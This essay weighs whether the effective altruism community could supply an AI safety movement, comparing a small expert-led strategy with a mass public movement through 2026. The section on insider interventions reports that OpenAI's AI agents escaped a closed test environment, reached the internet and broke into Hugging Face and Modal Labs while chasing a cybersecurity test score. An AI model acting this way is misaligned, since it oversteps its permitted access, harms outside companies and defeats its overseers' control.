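# The size and make-up of the effective altruism community, and whether it could supply an AI safety movement

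## What effective altruism asks of people, and what an activist base is

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy of using evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good and acting on them, and the community of people who follow it. It took shape between about 2007 and 2011 among charity researchers in the United States and philosophers in Oxford. Many members give a tenth of their income to charity or choose jobs where they expect to do an unusual amount of good, and over the past decade a growing number have turned to the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Many early advocates of AI safety came from this community. Whether a large political movement for AI safety could rely mainly on EA members, or would need much wider support, depends on what they have committed to do and what the movement would need people to do.

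### Origins

Most accounts of the community start with the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. In *Famine, Affluence and Morality*, an essay he wrote in 1971 during a refugee crisis in East Bengal, Singer imagined walking past a shallow pond and seeing a child drowning in it. He plainly ought to wade in and save the child, even though his clothes would get muddy. He argued that this is because we ought to prevent something bad whenever we can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. The principle applies however far away the person in need is, and however many other people could help but don't. It follows that giving to famine relief is a duty, though most people regard it as generosity.

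Singer complained that people had given too little money to help the refugees, and that they had also failed to write to their representatives, demonstrate in the streets or hold symbolic fasts. The community that formed around his argument decades later began by donating money.

GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends a few, came first. Eight friends who worked in finance had been looking into charities in their spare time and found little public information on what worked. According to GiveWell's *Our Story*, two of them, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs in 2007, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and made the research a full-time project. According to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord calculated that one charity could cure a person of blindness for about £24, so a professor who kept living like a student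 could pay for about 42,000 cures over his life. Ord and William MacAskill, a fellow philosopher, launched Giving What We Can in November 2009 as a society of people who promise to give away a large share of their income. In 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers. The two Oxford groups then needed a legal parent organization, and in December 2011 seventeen people voted to call it the Centre for Effective Altruism. They had not meant the name for public use, but it came into general use anyway.

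An agreed definition came later. *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) divides the idea into a research project, which works out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, and a practical project, which uses the answers. Unlike Singer's view, this definition includes no duty to sacrifice anything. In a 2015 survey, 80% of the community's leaders wanted to leave such a duty out. Members were more divided. In a self-selected survey of 1,843 of them in 2017, 56.5% thought of effective altruism as a moral duty or obligation and 37.7% as an opportunity. Recruitment was also a consideration, since Giving What We Can had tried presenting its pledge both ways and found that "opportunity" worked much better. Because the definition requires no sacrifice, effective altruism has no test of membership. Anyone who applies the principles is taking part, however little time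 or money they give, so any count of effective altruists depends on how much involvement the counter requires.

### How AI became one of the causes

Effective altruists choose among causes by asking how large a problem is, how much anyone can do about it and how neglected it is. The philosopher Richard Chappell, in an October 2026 explainer in The Standard, named the three big causes as global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk. The standard example on poverty is the insecticide-treated bednet. *Effective altruism in depth*, from the Centre for Effective Altruism, cites GiveWell's estimate that bednets save a child's life for about $5,500 on average. Work on animals has included a good deal of advocacy. The Open Wing Alliance, which has received significant money from donors inspired by effective altruism, has won more than 2,500 commitments from companies to stop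 buying eggs from caged hens.

Effective altruists took up AI as a catastrophic risk partly because many of them came to accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) persuaded many of them that AI could determine how that future goes. They were also influenced by the rationalist community, which grew up online around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and shared many members with effective altruism. Rationalists had worried since the 2000s that a superintelligent machine could wipe out humanity. AI safety also fit effective altruists' preference for neglected problems, because only a few thousand researchers work on making AI systems follow human values, while at least hundreds of thousands work on making them more powerful.

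Effective altruism's shift towards AI risk took years, and some of its later funders began as doubters. Karnofsky (2016) recalled having been generally sceptical of the community that had introduced him to Yudkowsky's research group, whose staff had seemed to think they might build general AI themselves, well ahead of everyone else. By 2016 Open Philanthropy, the large funder that grew out of GiveWell and now calls itself Coefficient Giving, had published a 2015 report on the risks of advanced AI and was moving money into the area. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, found that many effective altruist organisations had shifted their focus from global poverty to AI risk. The shift is incomplete. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP in *Under fire over AI, effective altruism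 wants to tell its own story* (2026) that AI safety now gets the most emphasis but that global health and development still gets much more money.

### The demanding commitments

The best-known commitment is the 10% Pledge, a public promise to give at least a tenth of one's income, for life or until retirement, to the organisations that will use it to help others most. About 11,000 people have taken it. The pledge is "enforced solely by your own conscience", according to Giving What We Can's *Pledge to give*, and members who can no longer keep it may resign. Giving What We Can's *How permanent is a giving pledge?* compares it to marriage, because people firmly intend to keep it and arrange their lives around it, knowing that circumstances might still prevent them from doing so.

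Early pledgers promised specifically to fight poverty in developing countries. Giving What We Can opened the pledge to any cause only in late 2014, as *GWWC Pledge History* recounts, despite objections that this would dilute what the organisation stood for. A pledger today may still give all their pledged donations to malaria charities and have no interest in AI.

Choosing a career for its impact can cost someone more than a tenth of their income. The paths that 80,000 Hours recommends include technical research on AI safety, AI policy, work on biological risks, journalism and running the operations of a useful organisation. A career chosen for its impact is harder to observe than a donation, since two people may hold the same government job, one because of effective altruism and the other without ever having heard of it.

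People who earn to give take a better-paid job than they otherwise would, provided it does no harm, and give away much of the extra, typically 20–50% of their whole salary. *Earning to give*, by 80,000 Hours, uses the example of Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer at Google, and his wife, Julia Wise. They pledged 30% of their income, often aimed for half, and by late 2022 had given about $2 million over 13 years. That year Kaufman left Google to work directly on detecting pandemics. The wider community had been shifting towards direct work since about 2015, because billionaire donors had made money seem plentiful and skilled people scarce. 80,000 Hours does not think earning to give is the best choice for most people.

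A committed effective altruist, then, is someone who gives at least 10% of their income or has chosen a career on effective altruist grounds.

### Four groups that are easy to confuse

Far more people like the ideas of effective altruism than live by them. More than 60,000 people subscribe to the effective altruism newsletter, but reading a monthly email predicts little about what someone will do. Some people go further and take part in the community by attending its conferences, posting on its forum or joining one of the hundreds of student and city groups that the Centre for Effective Altruism supports. Many of these participants are committed effective altruists, but many are not. Some committed effective altruists give a tenth of their income every year and never go to a meeting.

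Some people work on AI safety without being effective altruists. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) studied the research field's web forums, career advice, forecasting, papers and prizes, and showed that ideas from effective altruism were foundational to it. Critics said the field's ties to effective altruism produced ideological sameness, and it later broadened to include AI governance and the safety of whole systems (*Studying People to Study AI*, 2026).

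The boundary of this last group is unclear because people move in and out of it without changing jobs. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay by a member of the community, describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 and this year's attacks from the Trump administration have given them reasons to drop the name. Someone who chose AI safety on effective altruist grounds in 2016 and has since dropped the label is still committed by the definition above, but a survey that asks people how they identify will miss them.

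### Movement, strategy and base

The phrase "AI safety movement" is ambiguous. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a critique of AI safety's intellectual roots, uses it for a community of researchers. In the political sense, which matters for activism, it means the people and groups pressing companies and governments to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes the research field's purpose as preventing or reducing the harms that AI systems cause. That field overlaps with the political movement, but an engineer can spend a whole career making models safer without ever lobbying a legislator.

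People in the movement seek change in two ways. One is an inside strategy, which works through research, jobs in companies and government, and expert advice. It depends on expertise and access to decision-makers, neither of which requires large numbers of people. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) identified both as sources of AI researchers' influence. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* counts President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which included transparency rules, among the strategy's results. The Trump administration later rescinded the order.

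An outside strategy seeks change through public pressure, such as protests, petitions, lobbying by constituents and votes. In 2025 Michael Trazzi went on hunger strike for a week outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. He had been frustrated by a small, brief protest he attended with the campaign group PauseAI, and he told Transformer that a company feels pressure when people keep "coming every day". The same people can pursue both inside and outside strategies. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) records that Google's own employees revolted in 2018 over a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and the company then announced it would not renew the contract.

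Trazzi's point about coming every day is close to the definition of an activist base, which is the people a movement can count on for repeated, mostly unpaid action. A movement can have broad support without having a base. Thousands of people signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. The letter set off a worldwide argument about regulation but did not bring a pause, and its signatories became part of a base only if they took further action.

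Effective altruist reasoning is slightly at odds with unpaid action. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a corporate lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and volunteers at a charity, doing work worth the minimum wage. By billing one more hour and donating the fee, the lawyer could pay 100 people to do the same work. This reasoning holds for tasks like packing boxes, but not for joining a demonstration or visiting one's representative as a constituent, which have influence largely because the people doing them are unpaid.

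### The people a movement needs

Ideas, organisational resources and political opportunity together determine whether people mobilise, according to research that *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) traces to the sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald. Organisational resources alone require people in several different roles, and effective altruist commitments prepare someone much better for some of these roles than for others.

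| Role | What the person does | Fit with effective altruist commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Full-time paid work on policy, research or communications | Close: this is a career chosen for impact |
| Experts | Supply evidence, testimony and credible warnings | Close, especially for AI safety researchers |
| Donors | Pay for everyone else | Close, if they prefer AI to other causes |
| Organisers | Recruit people, run local groups and keep them going | Partial: good as a paid job, but much of it is unpaid evening work |
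| Volunteers | Turn up, write, telephone and knock on doors, repeatedly | Weak: neither the pledge nor a career choice covers it |
| Sympathetic voters | Let the issue affect how they vote | Very weak: what counts is numbers in each constituency |

Ten people who each give a tenth of their income can together pay one organiser as much as they earn on average, so a few thousand donors who all cared most about AI could support several hundred staff. The 11,000 or so pledgers live in 118 countries, fewer than a hundred per country on average, and although they cluster in the United States and Britain, they could not swing a national election in either. Effective altruists could therefore fairly clearly supply a movement's experts and probably its staff, but clearly not its voters. Whether they could fill the roles in between, above all those of organisers and volunteers, is open to argument.

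People who would rely on a small committed group and people who want a mass movement disagree about several factual questions, including how many effective altruists exist, how many more people would take up such demanding commitments if asked, and how many people a campaign needs. The present community might nearly be large enough if a few thousand persistent activists can win a law. If winning one takes a visible share of the population, no plausible growth in effective altruism would be enough, and a great deal would depend on whether people who tell pollsters they worry about AI will do anything about it. Even if they did, the movement might not keep its aim, because many newcomers would be angry about copyright, jobs or a nearby data centre and might care less about the severe risks that brought effective altruists to AI.

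## The case for relying on a small, committed group

Some people who would leave AI safety to a small, committed group want to enlarge the effective altruism community, because they think the world's worst problems need more talented and dedicated people. Others think nobody should build a popular movement for AI safety. A person can hold either view without the other. For example, someone who wants many more effective altruists could still welcome mass protests.

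### Enlarging the committed community

The Centre for Effective Altruism made growth a priority for 2025 and 2026. Its main reason is that people who take up effective altruist principles go on to do good through their jobs and donations. It also thinks that when many people let these principles guide large decisions in their lives, outsiders have more reason to take the principles seriously. The Centre has also become more confident that it can make the community grow, because it beat its targets by a wide margin in 2025.

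It hopes for lasting growth rather than a boom followed by a bust. It held back from advertising its board of jobs and other opportunities because it did not think the board was ready for more users. It tries to lead people from a first course or conference to work in which they can do an unusual amount of good.

The Centre makes this case for all of effective altruism's causes, so only some of the recruits would work on AI. Applied to AI, the argument is that ability matters more than numbers. One additional capable person testing models for a government might achieve more than a hundred additional people at a demonstration. But such recruits would do little for a movement that is short of volunteers and voters.

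### The case against a popular movement

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie think tank, made the fullest argument against a popular movement in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025. PauseAI was gaining support at the time, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares were about to publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public. Leicht urged funders and established safety organisations to keep well away from such efforts. *Should AI safety be a mass movement?*, a post on the rationalist community's forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion more tentatively. It leans towards addressing experts and policymakers, and lists the objections at some length.

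Much of Leicht's case rests on how technical AI safety policy is. He argued that nobody knows yet which rules would make advanced AI safe, and that the answer keeps changing with the technology. It depends partly on how good Chinese models are and on whether companies gain more from using extra computing power to train models or to run them. If a movement had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, or around special rules for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, its central demand would have been unworkable by 2025. A small group of professionals can drop an outdated demand quickly, but people who have marched for it may see dropping it as a betrayal.

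A movement would also struggle to tell whether it was succeeding. Road safety campaigners could move on from seat belts to car design and then to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying. There is no comparable measure for the risk of extinction. Some apparent victories could make things worse, for example if a company stopped releasing its most advanced models but kept using them internally.

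One reply is that voters can ask for a slower race and leave officials to work out the details. Leicht answers that a vague demand is easy to satisfy badly, since politicians can pass some law about AI and take the credit without reducing the severe risks. Later events have given him some support. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) observed that officials in Washington and people in the industry were warming to "pacing" AI development, although no one knew what that would mean in practice.

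The LessWrong post mainly argues that few people decide these matters and that it makes sense to talk to them directly. Officials manage some of the best-handled risks, such as biological weapons and asteroid impacts, without any popular demand. Their reasons include national power, economic stability and a wish to avoid future scandals. According to the post, President Biden's executive order on AI and the American controls on chip exports also owed little to voters. Most people struggle to care about a remote, strange-sounding risk until it has done visible harm, and by then it may be too late. A public debate could also split along party lines, with one party adopting AI safety and the other becoming much harder to work with.

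Some evidence suggests that the public is hard to mobilise. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, a study across several countries, tested political arguments about AI's economic effects. The arguments shifted people's policy preferences in the expected directions but made them less likely to take political action. They also reduced support for the more extreme petitions, which counts against the fear that public argument polarises people. The study was about jobs and automation, though, and people might respond differently to warnings of catastrophe.

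Some people within effective altruism don't accept that the decision belongs to a few. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez said that what voters understand and ask for will shape the rules. The LessWrong author concedes that AI safety has become a partisan issue, though activists did little to make it one, and that climate campaigners raised public concern about a risk that lay mainly in the future.

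Persuading a few hundred officials also looks quicker than persuading millions of voters, which matters if dangerous systems are only a few years away. But public concern can shift fast. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast recorded in September 2026, the writer Jasmine Sun recalled that politicians had been talking about data centres in mid-August, and that within a month worries about misaligned AI agents had merged with anger about data centres.

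Leicht's most distinctive worry is that the movement would drift from its founders' aims. He doubted that many people would join over the complicated arguments about losing control of AI, so organisers would have to recruit people angry about jobs, the environment, inequality or technology companies in general. Those causes are easier to explain and campaign on, so they would gradually take over. He compared this with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which held together people with very different grievances because it had one large, simple demand. Nobody could easily have turned the same crowd to another purpose, and UKIP, the party most closely tied to the cause, did badly in the years after the referendum. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, told Transformer that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would be overwhelmed by passionate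 people with a poor grasp of the problem, and gave arguments over data centres' water use as an example.

Felix De Simone of PauseAI US described a possible safeguard in the same article. His group accepts anyone worried about AI, for any reason, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. That should keep the demand stable for as long as the founders' allies control the organisation, but they may not keep control. By 2026 safety was already "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI, according to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*.

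Leicht also argued that a movement would cost AI safety its existing credibility. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike out a proposed federal ban on state AI laws, and Leicht attributed this to opposition that senators believed was genuine. Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist, was among the most vocal opponents. When politicians see 5,000 people campaigning against AI, they care less about those 5,000 votes than about what the campaign suggests many other people think. If they learn that safety funders recruited the 5,000, the campaign is no longer good evidence of wider opinion, and politicians may begin to discount even opposition that arose on its own. A movement would also hurt experts, because reporters cover dramatic protests more than careful research. Leicht accepted that radical groups can help moderate ones, but only when the public can tell them apart, and AI safety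 groups often share funders.

The weak point in this argument is that experts have been losing credibility through their ties to effective altruism, even without a mass movement. According to Eastland, in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, those ties nearly made outside safety evaluators unacceptable to the Trump administration. A group that relies on committed effective altruists has this problem everywhere, including in private meetings.

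### Narrow campaigns on specific harms

Leicht still wants to involve the public, but through a mixture of narrow organisations, each of which speaks credibly for one group or campaigns on one harm. His example is Encode, which presents itself as the voice of young people on AI and has backed laws against AI-generated sexual images of children. Others could represent workers worried about their jobs or artists worried about copyright. People who join such an organisation know its purpose, so it is less likely to drift from it. Its mistakes also do less damage to the researchers, because the public doesn't think of it as an AI safety group.

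This arrangement is clever, but it has drawbacks. A law against abusive images does nothing directly about an AI system that escapes control, so the narrow groups help with severe risks only when their interests coincide with those of safety researchers. Narrow groups can also still face accusations about their funding. The Stanford Review, a student newspaper hostile to effective altruism, has already traced Encode's funding to donors it links to the community. The broader alternative, meanwhile, has barely been tried. The EA Forum post *ai safety needs a different kind of movement* points out that almost no major AI safety organisation has worked on coalition-building or activism.

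### The record of the inside strategy

Defenders of the inside strategy can point to results besides Biden's executive order. The UK's AI Security Institute recruited leading technical staff from AI companies to evaluate models, and other countries copied it. In the European Union, safety advocates working within regulatory bodies championed parts of the AI Act of 2024, including its requirements on transparency and on red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its flaws. Transformer also reported that safety researchers inside the companies persuaded their employers to devote significant computing power to alignment research. Critics suspect that some of this is "safetywashing", which makes the companies look careful while they continue to develop AI.

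Much of this policy has proved fragile. Biden's executive order on AI has been revoked, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken the AI Act and delay parts of it. The American counterpart of the British institute has survived but has changed its name twice, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a briefing for companies by the law firm WilmerHale, predicts that Congress will ask whether changes of leadership and staff have weakened the center's capacity and independence.

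A few well-placed people clearly got governments to act, but they had less success in getting those governments, or the next ones, to keep acting. The Senate vote of 2025, which Leicht counts among AI safety's few political victories of the period, is also a problem for the small-group case because it came from popular opposition. He would reply that nobody should tamper with opposition like that by trying to organise it.

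### Two interventions by insiders in 2026

In 2026 people inside the AI companies twice changed the debate without a mass membership. The background was an accident that OpenAI revealed on July 21, in which its AI agents escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents had been trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test.

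A week later, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for a pause. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division signed, as did Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The letter had 1,171 signatures at one point and 1,324 when Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, recorded the count.

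Encode, the group Leicht holds up as a model, helped to organise the letter. The number of signatories overstates how much they agreed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes several of them, including Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but signed because he thought a plan would be better than a panicked response to a crisis.

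OpenAI responded to the letter by saying it agreed with potentially pacing development, and Anthropic welcomed the consensus, according to Gold's CNN report, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). It is hard to know how much the letter influenced these responses. The break-in had already shaken Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said it had forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Representative Ted Lieu had also introduced a bill on AI "kill switches" before the letter was out, two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

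Jacob Coxon's resignation reached far more people. Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left on September 8 and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that executives privately feared AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and he urged other researchers to demand different conditions (Khaleej Times, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). He was hopeful about agreements between American companies to slow down, but thought preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable. The Associated Press reported that 100 million people had seen his posts within two days (*'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic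 researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026).

On September 12, Amodei published an essay calling on companies to slow down together and accept outside scrutiny. Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. President Trump called the fears "a hoax", and his former AI adviser David Sacks accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hold back newer rivals, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

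On September 29 Trump and the heads of several large technology companies signed an accord under which companies should monitor their most advanced models, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor and give a board committee oversight of the whole process. The accord created no new legal requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Trump described it as "morally binding". The same day, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not even manage to introduce a joint bill before the November elections. In early December lawmakers were still circulating proposals, including compulsory independent evaluation and a permanent ban on superintelligence, with no consensus on which could pass, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond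 Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

Within ten weeks of the break-in, one resignation and a letter with some 1,300 signatures had helped to produce a presidential accord, though no law. This is good evidence that a few people with the right jobs can change what powerful people are willing to discuss. It is weaker evidence for relying on effective altruists, because the signatories' authority came from their work at the companies, and nobody has shown how many of them had any tie to the community. Moreover, Coxon succeeded by addressing the public. On ChinaTalk, Sun said Coxon's post reached well beyond the usual audience for AI safety, at a time when many people had already turned against AI and its data centres.

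The insiders also drew the kind of attacks that Leicht expected a popular movement to attract. WVIA's public radio guide, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, records that the Trump administration made effective altruism a target in the weeks after Coxon resigned, and that one Defense Department post called for "Americanism, not effective altruism". The Stanford Review alleged that effective altruists had planned the whole sequence of events. It relied mainly on old forum accounts, past jobs and shared funders, and on the timing of a Wall Street Journal interview with Coxon, published 18 minutes before his post appeared. This is evidence that people who knew one another planned a press launch, but it falls well short of showing that anyone staged a crisis.

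The case for a small group would be weakened most if politicians moved because of voters, and there is some evidence that they did. Eastland linked Trump's change of tone to the coming elections, and in one poll from that time more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter limits on AI. In an exit poll that November, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Nat Purser, who campaigns for compulsory audits of AI companies, told the Associated Press that she was more hopeful about federal rules than a year earlier, partly because the public had become more engaged. However, the exit poll asked about AI and data centres together, so the 56% may include voters who opposed a local data centre but had no view on superintelligence.

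## The case for a broad public movement

People who want a mass movement for AI safety think experts' private efforts to persuade the powerful aren't working. The fullest version of their argument is Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from April 2026, where "normies" means ordinary people outside the field. For years the field deliberately kept the public out, partly for fear that attention would set off a race to build superintelligence. That fear was reasonable, since Bostrom's bestseller on the subject helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. But the silence left room for industry lobbyists, populist politicians and a few violent individuals. Alex McCoy, who builds support on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that whichever groups bring organised voters will shape the law.

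Some of the field's founders have come to share this view. Yudkowsky and Soares long treated persuading the general public as a distraction. In February 2026 they met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss AI, and a month later Soares spoke at a street protest in San Francisco.

### Money and votes

Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict AI regulation, has $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). No group of experts has that much money. McCoy concludes that AI safety advocates will stay weaker than the industry unless they ally with groups that have their own power.

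The 2026 elections complicate this, because the safety side wasn't short of money. Public First, which backs candidates who want stricter oversight, spent more than $63 million, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). But Scripps News reported that Anthropic, an AI company, gave half of the $80 million that Public First Action had raised. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US, a former environmental campaigner, had warned in Transformer against treating some AI companies as the "good guys", since all of them are in the same race.

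Money also bought less than the donors hoped. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary in June even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Republicans lost nearly every statewide race in Texas in November, after Elon Musk had spent about $224 million there on their behalf.

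Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode at 15, thinks money sways elections mainly when voters already agree with the spenders or aren't paying attention (podcast interview, *Sneha Revanur on how a small team of activists…*, Qureshi, 2026). The cryptocurrency industry's committee won about 90% of its races in 2024 because few people choose candidates based on cryptocurrency policy. If she is right, getting voters to notice AI does more for safety than matching the AI industry's spending would. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that elites and institutions mostly settle issues that voters consider a low priority. It is hard to tell how much AI mattered in November, though, because Democrats did well across the country.

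In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, PauseAI's Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes describe a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on AI risk and more or less believes it. She does nothing, because no voter has written to her about it and acting would mean a fight with an industry her own government is courting. Something similar happened at PauseAI's conference in Brussels in February 2026, where one member, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with the group but asked for more public support. On this view, constituents' letters needn't be eloquent, because experts can supply the argument and the letters show how many voters care enough to write. PauseAI's *US Lobbying Guide* is accordingly written for people who have never lobbied anyone.

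Governments sometimes act without popular demand, as the LessWrong post pointed out. Da Rui and Fournes mention one example, the moratorium on human cloning, but answer that companies and governments have far stronger incentives to continue developing AI. That is a good answer for a pause, which would cost the companies a great deal, but it is less convincing for transparency rules like those in Biden's executive order.

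The order didn't last, and its supporters had no large constituency to defend it. Even modest bills have met resistance. California's SB 1047, in 2024, would have applied only to very large or expensive models and required their developers to publish safety plans, undergo annual outside audits and protect whistleblowers. The leading companies fought it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The EA Forum writer who complained that safety organisations neglect coalition-building concluded that the companies would resist any worthwhile rule, however moderate, so advocates should try to make a pause politically thinkable instead. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, had already written in *AMA* (2024) that she expected most of her group's impact to come from making moderate measures easier to pass, whether or not anyone ever signed a treaty.

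Revanur drew a more hopeful lesson from the veto. The bill got legislators used to the idea of regulating advanced models, and it prompted Newsom to convene a commission of experts. Their recommendations became the core of SB 53, which he signed in 2025. As of May 2026, a coalition of family-first conservatives, bereaved mothers, singers, actors and safety researchers had held off attempts by the industry's allies in Congress to override state AI laws. By her account, the law that experts had shaped survived partly because people with quite different worries also wanted states to keep their powers. This is some of the best evidence that broad support makes gains last. Voters can lose interest too, so somebody has to keep such a coalition together between fights.

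### Who can speak for everyone

In *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?*, Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025) examined AI activism for the research group Social Change Lab. They found a small movement, concentrated in rich countries and split between people working on present harms and people worried about extinction. Civic safety initiatives received less than 0.1% of the world's AI funding. They thought social movements might suit a technology that changes quickly and unpredictably, because a movement could press companies and governments to be as cautious as the public wants. A companion article in *Waging Nonviolence* (2025) acknowledged obstacles, including the industry's lobbying and the large benefits that AI might bring.

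A narrow community also struggles to claim that it speaks for everyone AI will affect. Akshyae Singh, who trains online video creators to explain AI risk, grew up in India and doubts that a group with few people like him can find solutions that serve him. Women are more than twice as concerned about AI as men, according to a 2025 survey that Transformer cites, but they hold few of the field's technical jobs. Seventeen prominent AI safety experts, surveyed about two years earlier on what the community was getting wrong, complained mainly of overly theoretical arguments and insularity. Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, said outsiders find it hard to trust the community's stated motives when its members act as they would if they were seeking power.

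People with no attachment to effective altruism have reached similar conclusions. In the AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy*, its co-director, Amba Kak, said the institute had focused on government policy but now thought such policy would fail unless people built power from below.

One objection to a broad movement is that an argument about AI risk is sound or unsound whoever makes it. Another is that protesters aren't a fair sample of the public either. The San Francisco crowd that Soares addressed consisted mostly of men, nearly all of them white. But although experts can estimate how likely an AI system is to escape control, their expertise doesn't determine how much of that risk a society should accept in exchange for, say, faster medical research. Organisations with large memberships have a better claim to speak on that than a crowd does.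 The Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition, which its founder describes in *You should start a local org to lobby your representatives*, began in February 2026 to show members of Congress that many kinds of constituents care about extinction risk. Two unions with about 1,000 members each have joined it, along with a university effective altruism group and the Pitt Democrats. The founder admits that this is a single early trial.

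A wider movement could also draw on far more talent. One generous estimate puts 10,000 Americans in the effective altruist and rationalist communities combined. About 170 of them would be lawyers, out of 1.3 million in the country. John Sherman, for example, had spent decades in television and video production and knew nothing about AI until he read an article by Yudkowsky in 2023. He now runs a nonprofit that explains AI risk to the public. His career also shows a risk of recruiting more widely. The Center for AI Safety hired him to lead its public engagement, then parted with him a little over two weeks later, when clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording.

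The fear that public campaigning will lead to violence became more pressing in April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about extinction risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer suggested that frightened people are more dangerous when they have no organised way to act, and noted that decades of climate activism had not led to the violence one might expect if warnings of catastrophe reliably radicalised people. This argument is plausible, but it relies on a comparison with a single movement.

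### Whether AI safety needs effective altruist ethics

The number of effective altruists need not limit the size of an AI safety movement, because people can want the same policy for very different reasons. An effective altruist might favour strict controls on AI out of concern for strangers, or for people who will live centuries from now, while someone with no such concerns might favour them simply to stay alive. A 1% chance of being killed by AI in the next ten years would be about eight times the average American's risk of dying on the roads, and a person who believes they face that risk needs no moral theory to want the government to act. Parents and workers also have ordinary reasons to want rules on chatbots or automation.

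Elmore was an effective altruist organiser for a decade before she broke with the community. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* she wrote that PauseAI "is not an ideology". Its members have to want a pause, but they don't have to give away a tenth of their income or accept longtermism. The coalition that defended state AI laws needed even less agreement, because its members only had to oppose the same proposal in Congress.

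Supporters who agree that AI needs rules may still disagree about how strict the rules should be and what they should cover, because their moral outlooks and motives differ. A seventy-year-old with a failing heart might sensibly accept some risk of catastrophe to get new medicines sooner, while a longtermist might prefer to wait decades. Someone afraid of losing their job might oppose the sale of AI systems to employers but not mind if a company built a more dangerous system for its own research.

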